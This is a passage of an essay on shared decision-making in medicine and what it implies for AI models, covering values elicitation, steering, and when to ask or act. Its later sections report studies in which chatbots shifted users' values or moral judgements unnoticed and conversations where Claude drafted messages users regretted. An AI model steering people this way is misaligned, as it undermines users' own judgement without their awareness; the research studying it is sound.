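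Stacey and colleagues don't publish the vote on this item or give a reason for its rank. The rank probably follows from the rule for sorting criteria, which made an item essential only if voters agreed that it was needed to reduce the risk of harmful bias. An item could therefore help patients without being essential. An aid without an exercise leaves the patient to weigh things up alone, which may be hard for her but does not push her towards either kind of dialysis.

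A badly designed exercise, however, can push her toward one option. Van Til and colleagues warn that the features must not overlap, or the exercise will count the same advantage twice. On Thursday the dialysis patient gave free time, security and household burden weights in the ratio 4:4:2, and hospital won. Suppose the designer had split free time into "free evenings" and "freedom to travel", and she had rated each 4. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, home would win by about 6.1 to 5.1, even though neither her values nor the facts about dialysis had changed.

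Leaving out a feature does the opposite, and patients can seldom add it themselves. Participants could add their own features in only three of the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed. If the dialysis patient would miss the other people on the ward, she could not record that in most of these programs.

### Clinicians seldom ask

Most patients are never asked what matters to them, let alone given an exercise to help them work it out. A 2022 review by Rake and colleagues covered almost 100 studies of decision-making in clinics and found that clinicians made little effort to learn the patient's perspective. When clinicians did ask, they asked only about physical health, and they seldom used the answer in the treatment plan. Toerien (2023) cites the review as background to her own research in *When neurologists solicit patients' treatment preferences*.

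Clinicians who have a decision aid may still not ask patients what they prefer. For *Elicitation of preferences in the second half of the shared decision making* (2020), Savelberg, Smidt and colleagues interviewed 20 Dutch women with early breast cancer. The women's hospital teams had volunteered for a project on shared decision-making, and had received advice, an educational video and a web-based aid to give to patients. Most of the women remembered being told that two operations had equal survival, but only a few remembered being asked which they preferred. Savelberg and colleagues describe this part of the process as "very limited to non-existent".

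The same women were very satisfied. Those who filled in a questionnaire about how far the decision had been shared gave an average score of 87 out of 100. Perhaps they valued kind, thorough explanations and did not miss being asked about their values because they had never expected it. Whatever the reason, a patient's high score is weak evidence that anyone asked about her values. The aid was more useful to some women than to others. Thirteen used it, including one who then asked for another appointment and changed her mind about the operation. None of the seven who did not use it had a high level of education.

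Patients with high blood pressure may not know they have a choice about treatment, which makes it hard for them to say what matters to them in making it. Johnson, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Shared decision making in consultations for hypertension*, followed 11 patients through 18 consultations in English general practice. Most of the patients thought changes to their treatment were necessary and did not see a choice. None of the clinicians checked what a patient had understood. One man, whose doctor had measured his blood pressure without discussing the result, tried to work it out by watching whether the doctor's eyes widened. The study was small and took place in one city.

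### What a question does in a real consultation

The effect of asking patients for their views depends on when the doctor asks, so asking more often isn't enough. Toerien and her colleagues found this by studying 223 consultations they recorded at two British neurology centres in 2012. They used conversation analysis, which looks at what people do with each turn of talk. They identified 623 points at which a decision came up about a treatment, test or referral, and collected 149 turns in which the neurologist explicitly invited the patient's view.

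In one consultation, a woman with possible multiple sclerosis mentioned some trouble with stairs. The neurologist offered her a short course of steroids or a referral to a specialist, then said he thought steroids might well help. She played the symptom down, saying that she was always carrying heavy bags because she worked in security and kept horses, and that the problem wasn't stopping her from doing anything. He recommended steroids again and asked, "How d'you feel about that". She paused for a second, said "Yeah", and a moment later added "I think". He then explained how she would get the prescription.

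The neurologist already had a good idea of the patient's preference when he asked her this open question. A researcher with a checklist would have counted it as asking about preferences, but by this point in the conversation it gave her one more chance to accept his recommendation, and she treated it that way. Toerien does not blame him, since he also had a duty to make sure she understood what the treatment could do for her.

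Asking patients what they want before making a recommendation avoids that pressure, but they may have to answer without knowing their options. A student planning a trip to Peru had headaches that her neurologist thought were migraines. The neurologist asked "D'you want this treated" before describing any treatment. She said she knew how to deal with migraines, and he told her it was up to her. She may have been right to decline, but nothing in the recording shows that she knew what she was declining. Another patient was asked whether her symptom was bad enough for her to want tablets, and she sensibly asked what kind of tablets.

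Toerien recommends that doctors announce that there is a decision, list the options with information about each, and then find out what the patient thinks. A few of the neurologists already did this. The patient learns enough to have a view, and gives it before the doctor does. Toerien's team derived the sequence from recordings, and it roughly matches a four-step model that other researchers had already proposed. The agreement is encouraging, though she does not test in her chapter whether patients decide better this way. She doubts that the sequence will become routine while doctors see their main job as fixing the patient's problem.

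An assistant helping with the job offer can make both of the neurologists' mistakes. If it drafts an acceptance and adds "How does that sound?", it has made a recommendation before asking what the user wants, and the easy answer is yes. If it opens with "Do you want to negotiate?", a user who has never negotiated may say no because she doesn't know what it would involve. When a question is worth the interruption, the assistant can follow Toerien's sequence by describing the possible replies and then asking which comes closest to what she wants.

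### When language models hear a patient's values

A patient who has worked out what matters to her and says so still needs the advice to change accordingly. In February 2026, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether this happens with four AI models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

He started with two case descriptions drawn from the records of Medicaid patients, one about cancer and one about heart disease. To each he added a statement of preference, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". He used 12 statements, an opposing pair on each of six subjects, including risk, cost and the burden of treatment. A thirteenth version gave no preference. He tested four models on every version of both cases, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

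Basu measured how far a patient's statement moved that rating as a share of the largest possible move (4 points), so a change from 3 to 2 scored 0.25. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their average scores ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about half a point to one point on the scale. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

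The models also differed when the patient stated no preference. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models, so in these two cases the choice of model affected the advice more than what the patient said she wanted. Basu hopes figures like these could go on labels disclosing a model's default values.

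He then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond more to the patient, using only the heart case. Requiring the model to list the patient's values before reasoning did not help. Its ratings across 12 statements could have moved by 48 points in total, and they moved by 7 instead of 8, lowering its score from 0.167 to 0.146. Making it score each treatment against several criteria, much as in the dialysis calculation, raised the movement to 11 points. None of the differences was statistically significant.

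This is a pilot study with two cases and one run of each trial. The three companies whose models did worst have all since replaced those models. The models also graded their own recommendations, and no doctor checked whether one graded 2 was really milder than one graded 3. More basically, nobody knows how far the recommendations should have moved. If a patient with chest discomfort says that she prefers natural remedies, good advice may barely change. A low score could therefore mean that a model ignored the patient, or that her condition left little room for her preference. Scores in the wrong direction are harder to explain this way.

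Language models can do better if they interview people first, on tasks where preferences can make a large difference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what kinds of post they would or wouldn't want. It also suggested directions and gave examples, so someone who had asked for "funny posts" might have to decide how much sarcasm to allow.

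Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. Another group received similar instructions but revised their descriptions without an interviewer, and their preferences split almost evenly. So the interview seems to have helped more than a second try alone. People who had left the most out of their first description liked the new feed best. Participants judged real posts, which is a fairer test than asking whether they enjoyed the interview, although some may have come to want what the model's examples suggested.

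A letter accepting a job is also harder to undo than a disappointing feed. For the user with the job offer, one trade-off question would probably help more than a set of sliders: "If they refused to raise the salary, would you still take the job?" If she says yes, the assistant can write a letter that asks for more money but makes clear she wants the job. If she says no, the letter should be firmer, and she may want to keep looking elsewhere. If she doesn't know, the assistant can suggest asking the employer for a few days. An assistant that replies "I understand that security matters to you" and then drafts the letter it would have written anyway has acknowledged her answer without using it.

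## Steering: influence the person does not notice

It is useful to ask the user with the job offer whether she would still take the job if the employer refused to raise the salary, but the question implies that she will ask for more money. If she hadn't thought of negotiating, she may now feel that she ought to, even though the assistant has said nothing false and recommended nothing.

Steering is moving a person towards an option or a value, intentionally or not, in a way she does not notice or has not accepted. A doctor can steer a patient on purpose, out of habit or by accident, and the patient may end up with the same treatment in each case.

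### Other ways to influence a decision

Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Students' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, place types of influence on a spectrum, with informing and recommending at the acceptable end, persuasion in the middle, and manipulating and coercing at the other end. They define persuasion as trying to change a patient's mind by reasoning with her after she has heard the information and a recommendation. Nudges don't rely on reasons in this way.

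| Kind of influence | What the helper does | With the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives facts that bear on the decision | "The letter says you have until Friday to reply." |
| Recommending openly | Names an option and presents it as the helper's own view | "I'd ask for more money." |
| Persuading by reasons | Argues for an option | "You said rent worries you, and this salary would barely cover it." |
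| Coercing | Makes it costly to refuse | "I won't help with anything else until you accept." |
| Steering | Makes one option more likely without her noticing or agreeing | Drafts an acceptance and asks, "Shall I make the ending warmer?" |

Steering is different from coercion, although its definition, taken literally, would include coercion because nobody accepts being threatened. A threat changes what will happen to the person if she refuses, while steering changes only how she sees her options.

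The words "or has not accepted" cover people who notice the influence but never agreed to it. A patient may realise that her surgeon brings every topic back to surgery, and put up with it because she needs him. Influence that a person agreed to in advance isn't steering. For example, a smoker might ask his doctor to frighten him about cancer at every visit.

Separating steering from informing is harder, because the same fact can do either. Aggarwal, Davies and Sullivan (2014), in *"Nudge" in the clinical consultation*, point out that clinicians usually have an opinion about what is best for the patient and may frame the information to match. One rough check is whether the influence would still work if the helper explained it. If a doctor says, "I'm mentioning numb fingertips because you play the violin," the patient still has a good reason to think twice about a drug with that side effect.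 But most patients who heard "I'm giving you the survival rate because the death rate might put you off surgery" would ask for the death rate.

Hidden influence doesn't seem rare in hospitals. Muckler and colleagues surveyed 237 students at one American medical school, and 44.7% had seen a physician try to influence a patient's decision without making that clear. Most (81.0%) had seen a physician try to influence a decision respectfully and openly. The students could only report the attempts they recognised, so these figures are weak evidence of how often physicians steer patients by accident.

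### Four hard cases

Suppose the user asks whether she should negotiate, and the assistant tells her a true story about a candidate who asked for more money and lost the offer. If she takes it as a sign of what usually happens, the assistant has steered her, because the story moves her towards accepting and she can't see that the assistant passed over others in which the employer simply agreed. If she had asked for the worst that could happen, the same story would have been a straight answer. So whether an anecdote steers depends on what the listener takes it as evidence for, and the assistant can often fix the problem by saying how typical the story is, or that it doesn't know.

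The order of questions is more awkward, because one of them has to come first. An assistant could open with "What would you do with a higher salary?" or "How would you feel if they withdrew the offer?", and each probably makes a different decision more likely. It is more sensible to count an order as steering only when it consistently favours one option, because if every order that affects the answer counted, nobody could ask two questions without steering. In *Influential Factors when Making Decisions About Dementia Medications in Memory Assessment Services*, Kelley, Surr and colleagues (2025) describe an example from English memory clinics, where one clinician realised only during a research interview that they put a drug's benefits or side effects first according to their own preference.

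Tone can favour an option too. "Accepting would be a fantastic next step! You could also negotiate" mentions two options but expresses enthusiasm for only one. It would be cold not to congratulate a user who writes "I got the job!!", but the assistant can be pleased about the offer without favouring acceptance. *Clinicians' views and experiences of prescribing oral anticoagulants for stroke prevention*, a review of interview studies, found that some doctors chose their words carefully to lead patients to the decision the doctors considered right. If a patient notices and asks, "You think I should take it, don't you?", an honest yes makes the recommendation explicit, and she can then ask why.

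The most difficult case is the tidy summary. The user writes, "The money's fine, I suppose, and my mum is thrilled, but I keep thinking about the hours." The assistant replies, "So you're happy with the salary and your family supports you, and your one concern is the hours." This changes her doubtful "I suppose" to "happy" and reduces the thing she keeps thinking about to one item in a list. All three facts are roughly there, but she sounds much closer to accepting the job than she did in her own message.

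This is probably the most effective of the four, because the user will take the summary as an account of her own views. She might be wary of an assistant's opinion, but she has less reason to be wary of what she has just said herself. The Emanuels' interpretive doctor could make the same mistake. A summary that kept her hedge ("fine, you suppose") and still presented the hours as what was on her mind would be less tidy but more accurate.

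### A doctor's favourable remark

To study steering, researchers need to compare two groups of people who differ only in whether someone tried to influence them. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021) did this with videos in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*. They recruited 684 people in the Netherlands, of whom 324 were patients with cancer, kidney disease or a rheumatic disease and 360 had none of these conditions. Each person imagined being the patient while watching one video, about four or five minutes long, in which an actor playing a doctor described two treatments. In the kidney videos, for example, the choice was between dialysis in hospital three times a week and dialysis at home every night.

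The researchers wrote two additions to the doctor's script. Each viewer heard both additions, only one, or neither (a two-by-two design). In all four versions, the doctor said the patient was eligible for two treatments, each with pros and cons.

One addition was meant to create choice awareness. The doctor said "it is important that we discuss what is important to you" and what feels best. He continued, "Then we can decide which [type of treatment] would suit you best." After describing the options, he said it was important "to see together which of the two fits you best".

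The other addition was favourable remarks about one treatment, though the doctor never said that he recommended it. He began, "I have very good experiences with [treatment option X]", and added that "patients such as you whom I see do very well" on it. Later he said, "They are both good options", but then mentioned an advantage of the one he liked. In the kidney videos, the advantage was that hospital dialysis was "a bit less of a hassle at home". He finished by repeating that patients generally do very well on the treatment he liked.

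Viewers then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (the treatment the doctor favoured) to 10 (the other treatment). The average was 4.7 among people who heard the favourable remark and 5.3 among people who did not.

The effect is small. A gap of 0.6 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the remark explained only about 1% of the variation in people's preferences. Most viewers would have given much the same answer without it. Pieterse and colleagues add that video experiments show the direction of an effect better than its size in a real clinic. A patient may be more easily swayed by a doctor she has known for years, but she can also ask that doctor questions.

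The remark had little measurable effect on viewers' opinions of the consultation. They rated how much room the doctor would give them to take part in the decision at 5.0 out of 7 if they had heard the remark and 5.1 if they had not, which was not a significant difference. The researchers also detected no difference in trust or satisfaction, though the trial could have missed small ones, particularly as it measured each with a single question. Still, a hospital that relied on patient surveys would have had no reason to suspect that this doctor was changing people's preferences.

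Telling viewers that their views mattered made them feel slightly more involved (5.2 against 5.0), but it did not detectably weaken the effect of the favourable remark. An assistant that says "it's entirely your decision" and then praises one option may therefore give the user a feeling of control but little protection from the influence of that praise.

Whether the remark counts as steering is debatable, because many viewers noticed it. People who heard it were more likely to agree that the doctor had indicated which treatment seemed best (4.9 out of 7, against 3.6). Across the whole sample, 88% said that a doctor's preference would influence them at least to some extent, and 81% said they would appreciate that. On a strict reading of the definition, people who notice an influence and welcome it haven't been steered.

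Pieterse and colleagues reply that people's estimates of how much a doctor would influence them did not predict which treatment they preferred. They conclude that the remark steered viewers whether or not they were aware of it. That analysis is weaker than it sounds because half the viewers heard no remark, so there was no influence for their estimates to predict. Checking whether the remark had more effect on viewers who expected to be influenced would have been more informative.

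A better reason to call it steering is that the doctor presented his preference as a report of how well patients do. A viewer could notice that he preferred hospital dialysis and still take "patients do very well on it" as evidence that it works better, even though he didn't say how well his patients do on dialysis at home. If he had said, "I lean towards hospital dialysis, mostly because I've seen more of it", the viewer would have known how much weight to give his opinion.

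### Assistants told to recommend nothing

The doctor's remark is easy to find in a script. Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai looked for influence that would be harder to find in their September 2026 study, *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under a prompt that named no values and told each assistant to help the user think, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them".

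The 200 participants, all adults in the United States, went through three rounds. In each, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote a reply giving advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. One request came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in one that they and their partner liked. The others were about an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and a young man planning to move out of a household that depended on him.

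Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 talked to one of the assistants for up to ten minutes. The control group of 50 read a fixed text about the same request and could not reply to it. AI had written the text, and it appeared on the same screen under the same "Thinking partner" label. The round therefore compared talking with AI to reading AI-written text, and it doesn't show the effect of AI compared with no AI.

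The researchers calculated a score for personal focus from the questionnaire, in which people rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble descriptions of a person. They took the average rating for values such as independence and success and subtracted the average for values such as security, tradition and care for others. A positive score means that a person prioritizes her own interests over her relations with others.

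All four groups started with negative scores. After the second round, the people who had talked to ChatGPT had moved 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the control group. Divided by the starting standard deviation of 0.84, that gives an effect size of d = 0.51. The effect sizes for Claude and Gemini were 0.46 and 0.37. These effects are small to medium, and about as large as those of exercises designed to change people's values. They came mainly from people giving more importance to achievement and status, while their concern for others hardly fell.

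By the end of the third round, which involved a new request and no AI, the difference from the control group had shrunk to almost nothing.

The study does not show that the assistants changed anyone's decision. Participants were advising strangers, and people may think differently about their own jobs and families. Rahman and colleagues also did not score which option the advice favoured, so the questionnaire answers could have shifted while the advice stayed the same.

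It is also unclear how much of the shift was steering. The conversations gave people about four more minutes to think than reading the fixed text did. A live assistant could also bring up new points, whereas the fixed text only restated points from the original request. If someone gave more weight to a career because the assistant mentioned a real advantage she had missed, that is closer to informing than steering. But assistants from three companies all made people keener on achievement, although the prompt did not tell them to favor any direction. Extra time to think is unlikely to explain this consistent shift by itself.

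A shift that fades by the next task is harmless in many conversations, but people often act while they are still talking to the assistant. The user with the job offer could send her acceptance in those ten minutes, and she would still have the job when her priorities returned to normal.

Participants liked all three assistants and rated each above the midpoint on every measure, including trust and answer quality. These ratings did not predict whose priorities had shifted. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Yue Teng and colleagues earlier in 2026, in which one chatbot had instructions to change people's moral judgements. A five-minute conversation with it changed those judgements for two weeks, yet people found it about as likeable and convincing as a neutral chatbot that did not change them.

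### What happens in real conversations

Experiments like these can show that influence is possible, but not how often it matters to people who use assistants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

They defined two problems that bear on steering. A person's value judgements become distorted when they move away from what she really values, for example if an assistant leads her to put salary above creative work that matters more to her. Her actions become distorted when they no longer fit her values, for example if she sends a break-up message that an assistant wrote and it isn't what she would have said. (A third category covers false beliefs.)

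A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out conversations where distortion was barely a concern, such as most coding help. A stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Severe" meant that a user systematically handed over her moral judgements, or left many decisions in different parts of her life to the assistant. When the researchers compared the stronger model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level.

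The table combines their results with further figures from a summary that Anthropic published.

| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 70 | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 47 | About 1 in 113 | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Most signs of distorted actions came from people who had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential for distortion, including false beliefs, was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in roughly 8% of them.

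Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgements, but this offers limited reassurance because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who has taken on an assistant's priorities without noticing has no reason to complain. The researchers acknowledge this, comparing such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise only years later.

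These figures don't measure the rate of steering either. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to them. A user who asks for a verdict knows that she is being influenced. She may still not realise how many assumptions about what she wants go into a finished message, which is how the first acceptance letter went wrong for the user with the job offer. That user made only one request, and the rating scheme is meant to identify people who repeatedly hand over their decisions, so it would probably have rated her conversation mild at most. The scheme is likely to miss much of the steering in the four hard cases, and it also counts conversations that involve no steering.

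To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of over 500,000 exchanges that people had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the conversation contained signs that a distorted value judgement or action had actually occurred. This lower share partly reflects how the signs were defined, since regret was one of them. People who leave ratings are also not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Even so, the ratings gave no sign that people disliked being told what to value, though such a dislike ought to have shown up in them.

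Developers use people's preferences to train assistants, so this could affect how assistants behave. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. These top-scoring answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. That is better than rewarding such answers, but training of this kind wouldn't get rid of them.

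### Why "do not steer" is not enough as a rule

Instructing an assistant not to steer may not be enough. The prompt in the Rahman study came close to that instruction, and people's priorities still shifted. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dutch Breast Cancer Surveillance Decision Aid* describes consultations in which professionals offered women a choice of how to organise their check-ups after treatment. In almost all of them, the professionals stressed that the patient's preferences would guide the decision. Some then told the patient what they would normally advise, adding that she could choose something else. The researchers called this unintended steering. It was more open than the remark in Pieterse's videos, but it made every other choice a departure from the norm.

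To follow the rule "Do not steer", the helper has to detect an influence that the helper may not know about. Asking the user doesn't solve the problem, because people in these studies were about as satisfied when something had influenced them as when it hadn't, and sometimes more so. A general warning that AI can be biased doesn't seem to help much either. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people wrote about social issues with a deliberately biased assistant. Their attitudes shifted towards the assistant's position, most didn't notice, and warnings did not reduce the effect.

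The rule could also make an assistant less useful. A cautious assistant might withhold anything that favours one option, even a warning that the offer with the £400 "training deposit" looks fraudulent.

Narrower rules are easier to follow, and someone else can check them by reading the conversation. If the assistant tells a story about negotiating that ended badly, it should say whether that is typical. If it has a view, it should call it a view and give its reasons. If it summarizes what the user said, it should keep her doubts as strong as she expressed them. These rules would not catch everything. If an assistant consistently ordered its questions in a way that favored one option, the pattern might be invisible in any single conversation. The effect of the doctor's remark appeared only when Pieterse and colleagues compared the averages of two groups of 342 people. Developers would also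 need to compare groups to find patterns like these.

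## When to ask, recommend or act

An assistant that followed every rule so far could still be exhausting to use. It doesn't need to discuss options before fixing a typo, just as a doctor doesn't need to discuss them before treating a patient who has stopped breathing. Most people who write about shared decision-making accept that it doesn't suit every decision, but they disagree about which ones it suits.

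### Decisions that medicine does not share

*A visit to the doctor* (van der Horst, 2026) shows the disagreements most clearly. It reviews 92 papers and sorts decisions by whether the papers recommend that doctors share them with patients. The papers agree about emergencies. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis should start antibiotics, because a discussion would take time the patient doesn't have. *Seven principles of consent*, MDU Journal's summary of British guidance, points out that even then a conscious patient has to consent. Another exception is treatment that goes against the patient's goals. A terminally ill man who is struggling to breathe may not want a tube down his throat, so it helps if his doctors asked him about it months earlier.

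A decision can be quick without being an emergency. For example, some of the papers recommended that doctors in emergency departments share with patients the choice between glue and stitches for a cut, a choice that takes a minute to explain.

The papers disagreed most about decisions with one clearly better option. Some argued that a patient with sepsis has no real choice about antibiotics, so the doctor should inform him, get his consent and perhaps persuade him. Others thought a shared discussion could still help. Two groups used the same example of a parent who wants antibiotics for a child's viral infection. One expected the parent to accept going home without a prescription after talking it through, and the other doubted that sharing the decision would work. *The limits of shared decision making* (Elwyn, Price and colleagues, 2023) takes the second view. Antibiotics wouldn't help the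 child and could add to resistance, so the doctor can listen and negotiate but has no second reasonable option to offer.

Calling a treatment "clearly better" can involve an unstated value judgement, though. A blood transfusion may be the best treatment by any medical measure, but a Jehovah's Witness may refuse it because he believes it endangers his eternal life.

Doctors also skip the discussion when a choice seems trivial, such as which of two similar bandages to use. One objection is that patients who never practise on small decisions will be unprepared for large ones. Another is that patients differ about which decisions are small. As van der Horst says, doctors would ideally ask them, but nobody could do that for every decision in a working day. The GMC's *Decision making and consent*, the guidance from Britain's regulator of doctors, leaves the matter to the doctor's judgement, but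 tells doctors to consider how urgent and complex the decision is, how risky the options are, and how the outcome would affect this particular patient.

An AI assistant can borrow most of this approach from medicine. If a user writes that her toddler has just swallowed bleach, the assistant should tell her to call for help rather than list options. When the choice is minor, such as between two synonyms, it can decide without asking her.

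### Patients who want the doctor to decide

Shared decision-making may not apply when a patient would rather not choose, according to the review *The impact of shared decision-making on the treatment of anxiety*. The GMC's guidance is stricter: if an adult who is capable of deciding asks the doctor to decide, the doctor should explain that nobody else can make the decision for them, and that the patient needs some basic information before treatment goes ahead. This usually includes what the options are and what they are meant to achieve.

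The basic information matters because patients can mean different things by "you decide." One woman may say it after reading about both breast cancer operations and concluding that she could live with either. Another may say it because she lost track of the conversation ten minutes earlier. If the surgeon picks for both women, he respects the first woman's informed decision to leave the choice to him, but the second never had a chance to make an informed decision.

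*Shared decision-making with patients with limited health literacy* (Vriese, Knottnerus and colleagues, 2025) is a Dutch interview study in which 15 general practitioners describe the second kind of patient. The doctors worked in poorer areas, and many of their patients had trouble finding, understanding or using health information. Some were quiet and hesitant. When one doctor asked patients about their values, they usually answered, "Well, but you're the doctor, just do what's best for me." The doctors thought limited understanding of the illness or the medical information might be part of the reason.

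Many doctors admitted that they became more directive when a patient seemed passive. They presented a single option and asked for consent, or left the alternatives out. This is understandable in a short appointment, and one doctor said listing everything would overwhelm the patient. But leaving out alternatives removes the information that might have made the patient less passive. At her next appointment she will know just as little about her choices, and the doctor will have another reason to think she doesn't want any.

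The wording of the question made a difference too. One doctor got blank stares when asking patients how they thought they would improve their health, and suggested asking "What would help you feel better?" instead. Many doctors booked a second appointment to give patients time to think. These are doctors' impressions, since Vriese and colleagues did not interview any patients for this study, and only two of the 15 doctors had any training in health literacy. Still, they fit an earlier review of patients' own accounts, in which many said they were unable rather than unwilling to take part in decisions.

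When a patient first says "you decide", the doctor should probably take it as a sign that something needs explaining. She can describe the options again in concrete terms and ask whether the patient would still like her to choose. If the patient says yes, the doctor should believe her. Pressing further can do harm, particularly to people who are seriously ill. Elwyn and colleagues describe a 63-year-old with incurable lung cancer who is already anxious and says she wants to spend her last days peacefully. They suggest offering her comfort and guidance instead of asking her to make another explicit decision about second-line drugs. Her doctor can base that guidance on her stated wish.

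Users often delegate choices to assistants, usually with good reason. A user who says "I'm going to negotiate, you pick the wording" has given a considered instruction. If a user says "I don't know, whatever you think" about something important, the assistant should explain in a sentence what the choice is before making it.

### "What would you do?"

A patient who asks for the doctor's opinion hasn't necessarily handed over the decision. *What would you recommend doctor?* (Sherlock, Wood and colleagues, 2019) examines how surgeons respond to such requests. The researchers recorded 50 consultations with 25 women in Cardiff who had early breast cancer and could choose between mastectomy and lumpectomy. Six of the women asked for a recommendation, and so did the partners of two others.

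Only one surgeon gave a recommendation. The rest explained that survival was equal and the choice was personal. One laughed and said "we don't recommend", and the patient then apologised for asking a silly question. Another patient tried five times over two consultations to leave the decision to the surgeon. When he told her, "Unfortunately I can't decide for you", she replied, "But you're the specialist".

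These clinicians had all been trained in shared decision-making, and some evidence supports their reluctance. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, a randomised study of an imaginary decision, found that a recommendation changed people's preferences. The researchers warn that this can happen even when patients know they should give weight to their own views. People whose earlier attitude conflicted with the recommendation also became less certain of their decision and less satisfied with it.

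But patients mostly want a recommendation. In *Patient and physician views of shared decision making in cancer*, most patients wanted to hear the doctor's, including what the doctor would choose for a family member, while most of the doctors were negative or ambivalent about giving one. A patient who doesn't get a recommendation may feel abandoned with a frightening decision. Doctors who don't give one can still influence the choice. In *The views of women and their physicians on decision-making*, a study of treatment for incontinence, doctors said they chose only when a patient asked them to, but the study found that the more they preferred a treatment, the more they tried to steer patients towards it. An open recommendation would at least have let those patients know what the doctor preferred, so that they could disagree.

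As a compromise, Elwyn and colleagues' 2025 primer for clinicians advises doctors to "park" a recommendation until the patient has said what she thinks, and to tell her that they will give one afterwards if she wants it. Sherlock and colleagues set similar conditions. The patient should know that her views count and understand the pros and cons of every option, and the doctor should have dealt with her concerns and preferences. The one surgeon who did answer doesn't clearly meet these conditions. In the published extract, he recommends the smaller operation because the tumour is small, and doesn't mention anything the patient has told him.

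Setting the recommendation aside at first, like Toerien's sequence, works well if the patient has a view. It works less well if she has none, because she may wait for the doctor to go first. The doctor could then make the recommendation conditional: "If a second operation would bother you more than losing the breast, I'd suggest a mastectomy. If it's the other way round, I'd suggest the lumpectomy." This gives her some guidance and shows her which question she still has to answer.

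An assistant can do the same when the user with the job offer asks what it would do. It can't answer literally, because it has no rent to pay. One of the Cardiff surgeons had a similar difficulty because he had never been in his patient's position, as he told her husband. The assistant can ask what is making the user hesitate, then say what it would recommend for someone with that worry. If she has answered once and still wants an opinion, the assistant should give one rather than keep asking.

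### A rule for asking or acting

Most of the time nobody has asked the assistant for a recommendation. It has an unclear request and has to choose between asking a question and getting on with the work. Suppose for now that the user with the job offer has already decided what to tell the employer and just forgot to say. Then a simple rule works quite well. The assistant should ask if

*p* × *C* > *q*

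where *p* is the chance that its reading is wrong, *C* is what a wrong reading would cost her, and *q* is what the question would cost her.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the assistant drafts the wrong letter, and that fixing it would take the user 2 minutes. If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the user will spend an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes on fixes. A question would take 1 minute to read and answer, so the assistant should write the draft.

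Now suppose the assistant has access to her email and will send the letter itself. With *p* at 0.3, a question is worth asking if a mistake would be worse for her than losing 1 ÷ 0.3 minutes, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Turning down a job she wanted would be far worse than that. Even if the chance of error were only 1 in 100, the threshold would be 100 minutes, and the assistant should still ask. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives a similar example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

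The rule applies only if the answer will remove all doubt. If a question would only lower the chance of error from 0.3 to 0.1, it saves 0.2 × *C* on average, so asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 5 minutes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version in *Value of Information*. Their system estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages these estimates, and subtracts how good its best action would be without asking. It asks only if the difference outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, the system earned 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions about the disease. Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

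An assistant can also learn by acting, because the user may correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) included this possibility when calculating the value of asking. In a question-answering test, their system asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more. In a separate test of planning household cooking, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The reasoning models they tested asked for very little clarification at higher levels of reasoning effort. These models seem to have used the extra effort to improve their answers to the question as they had interpreted it.

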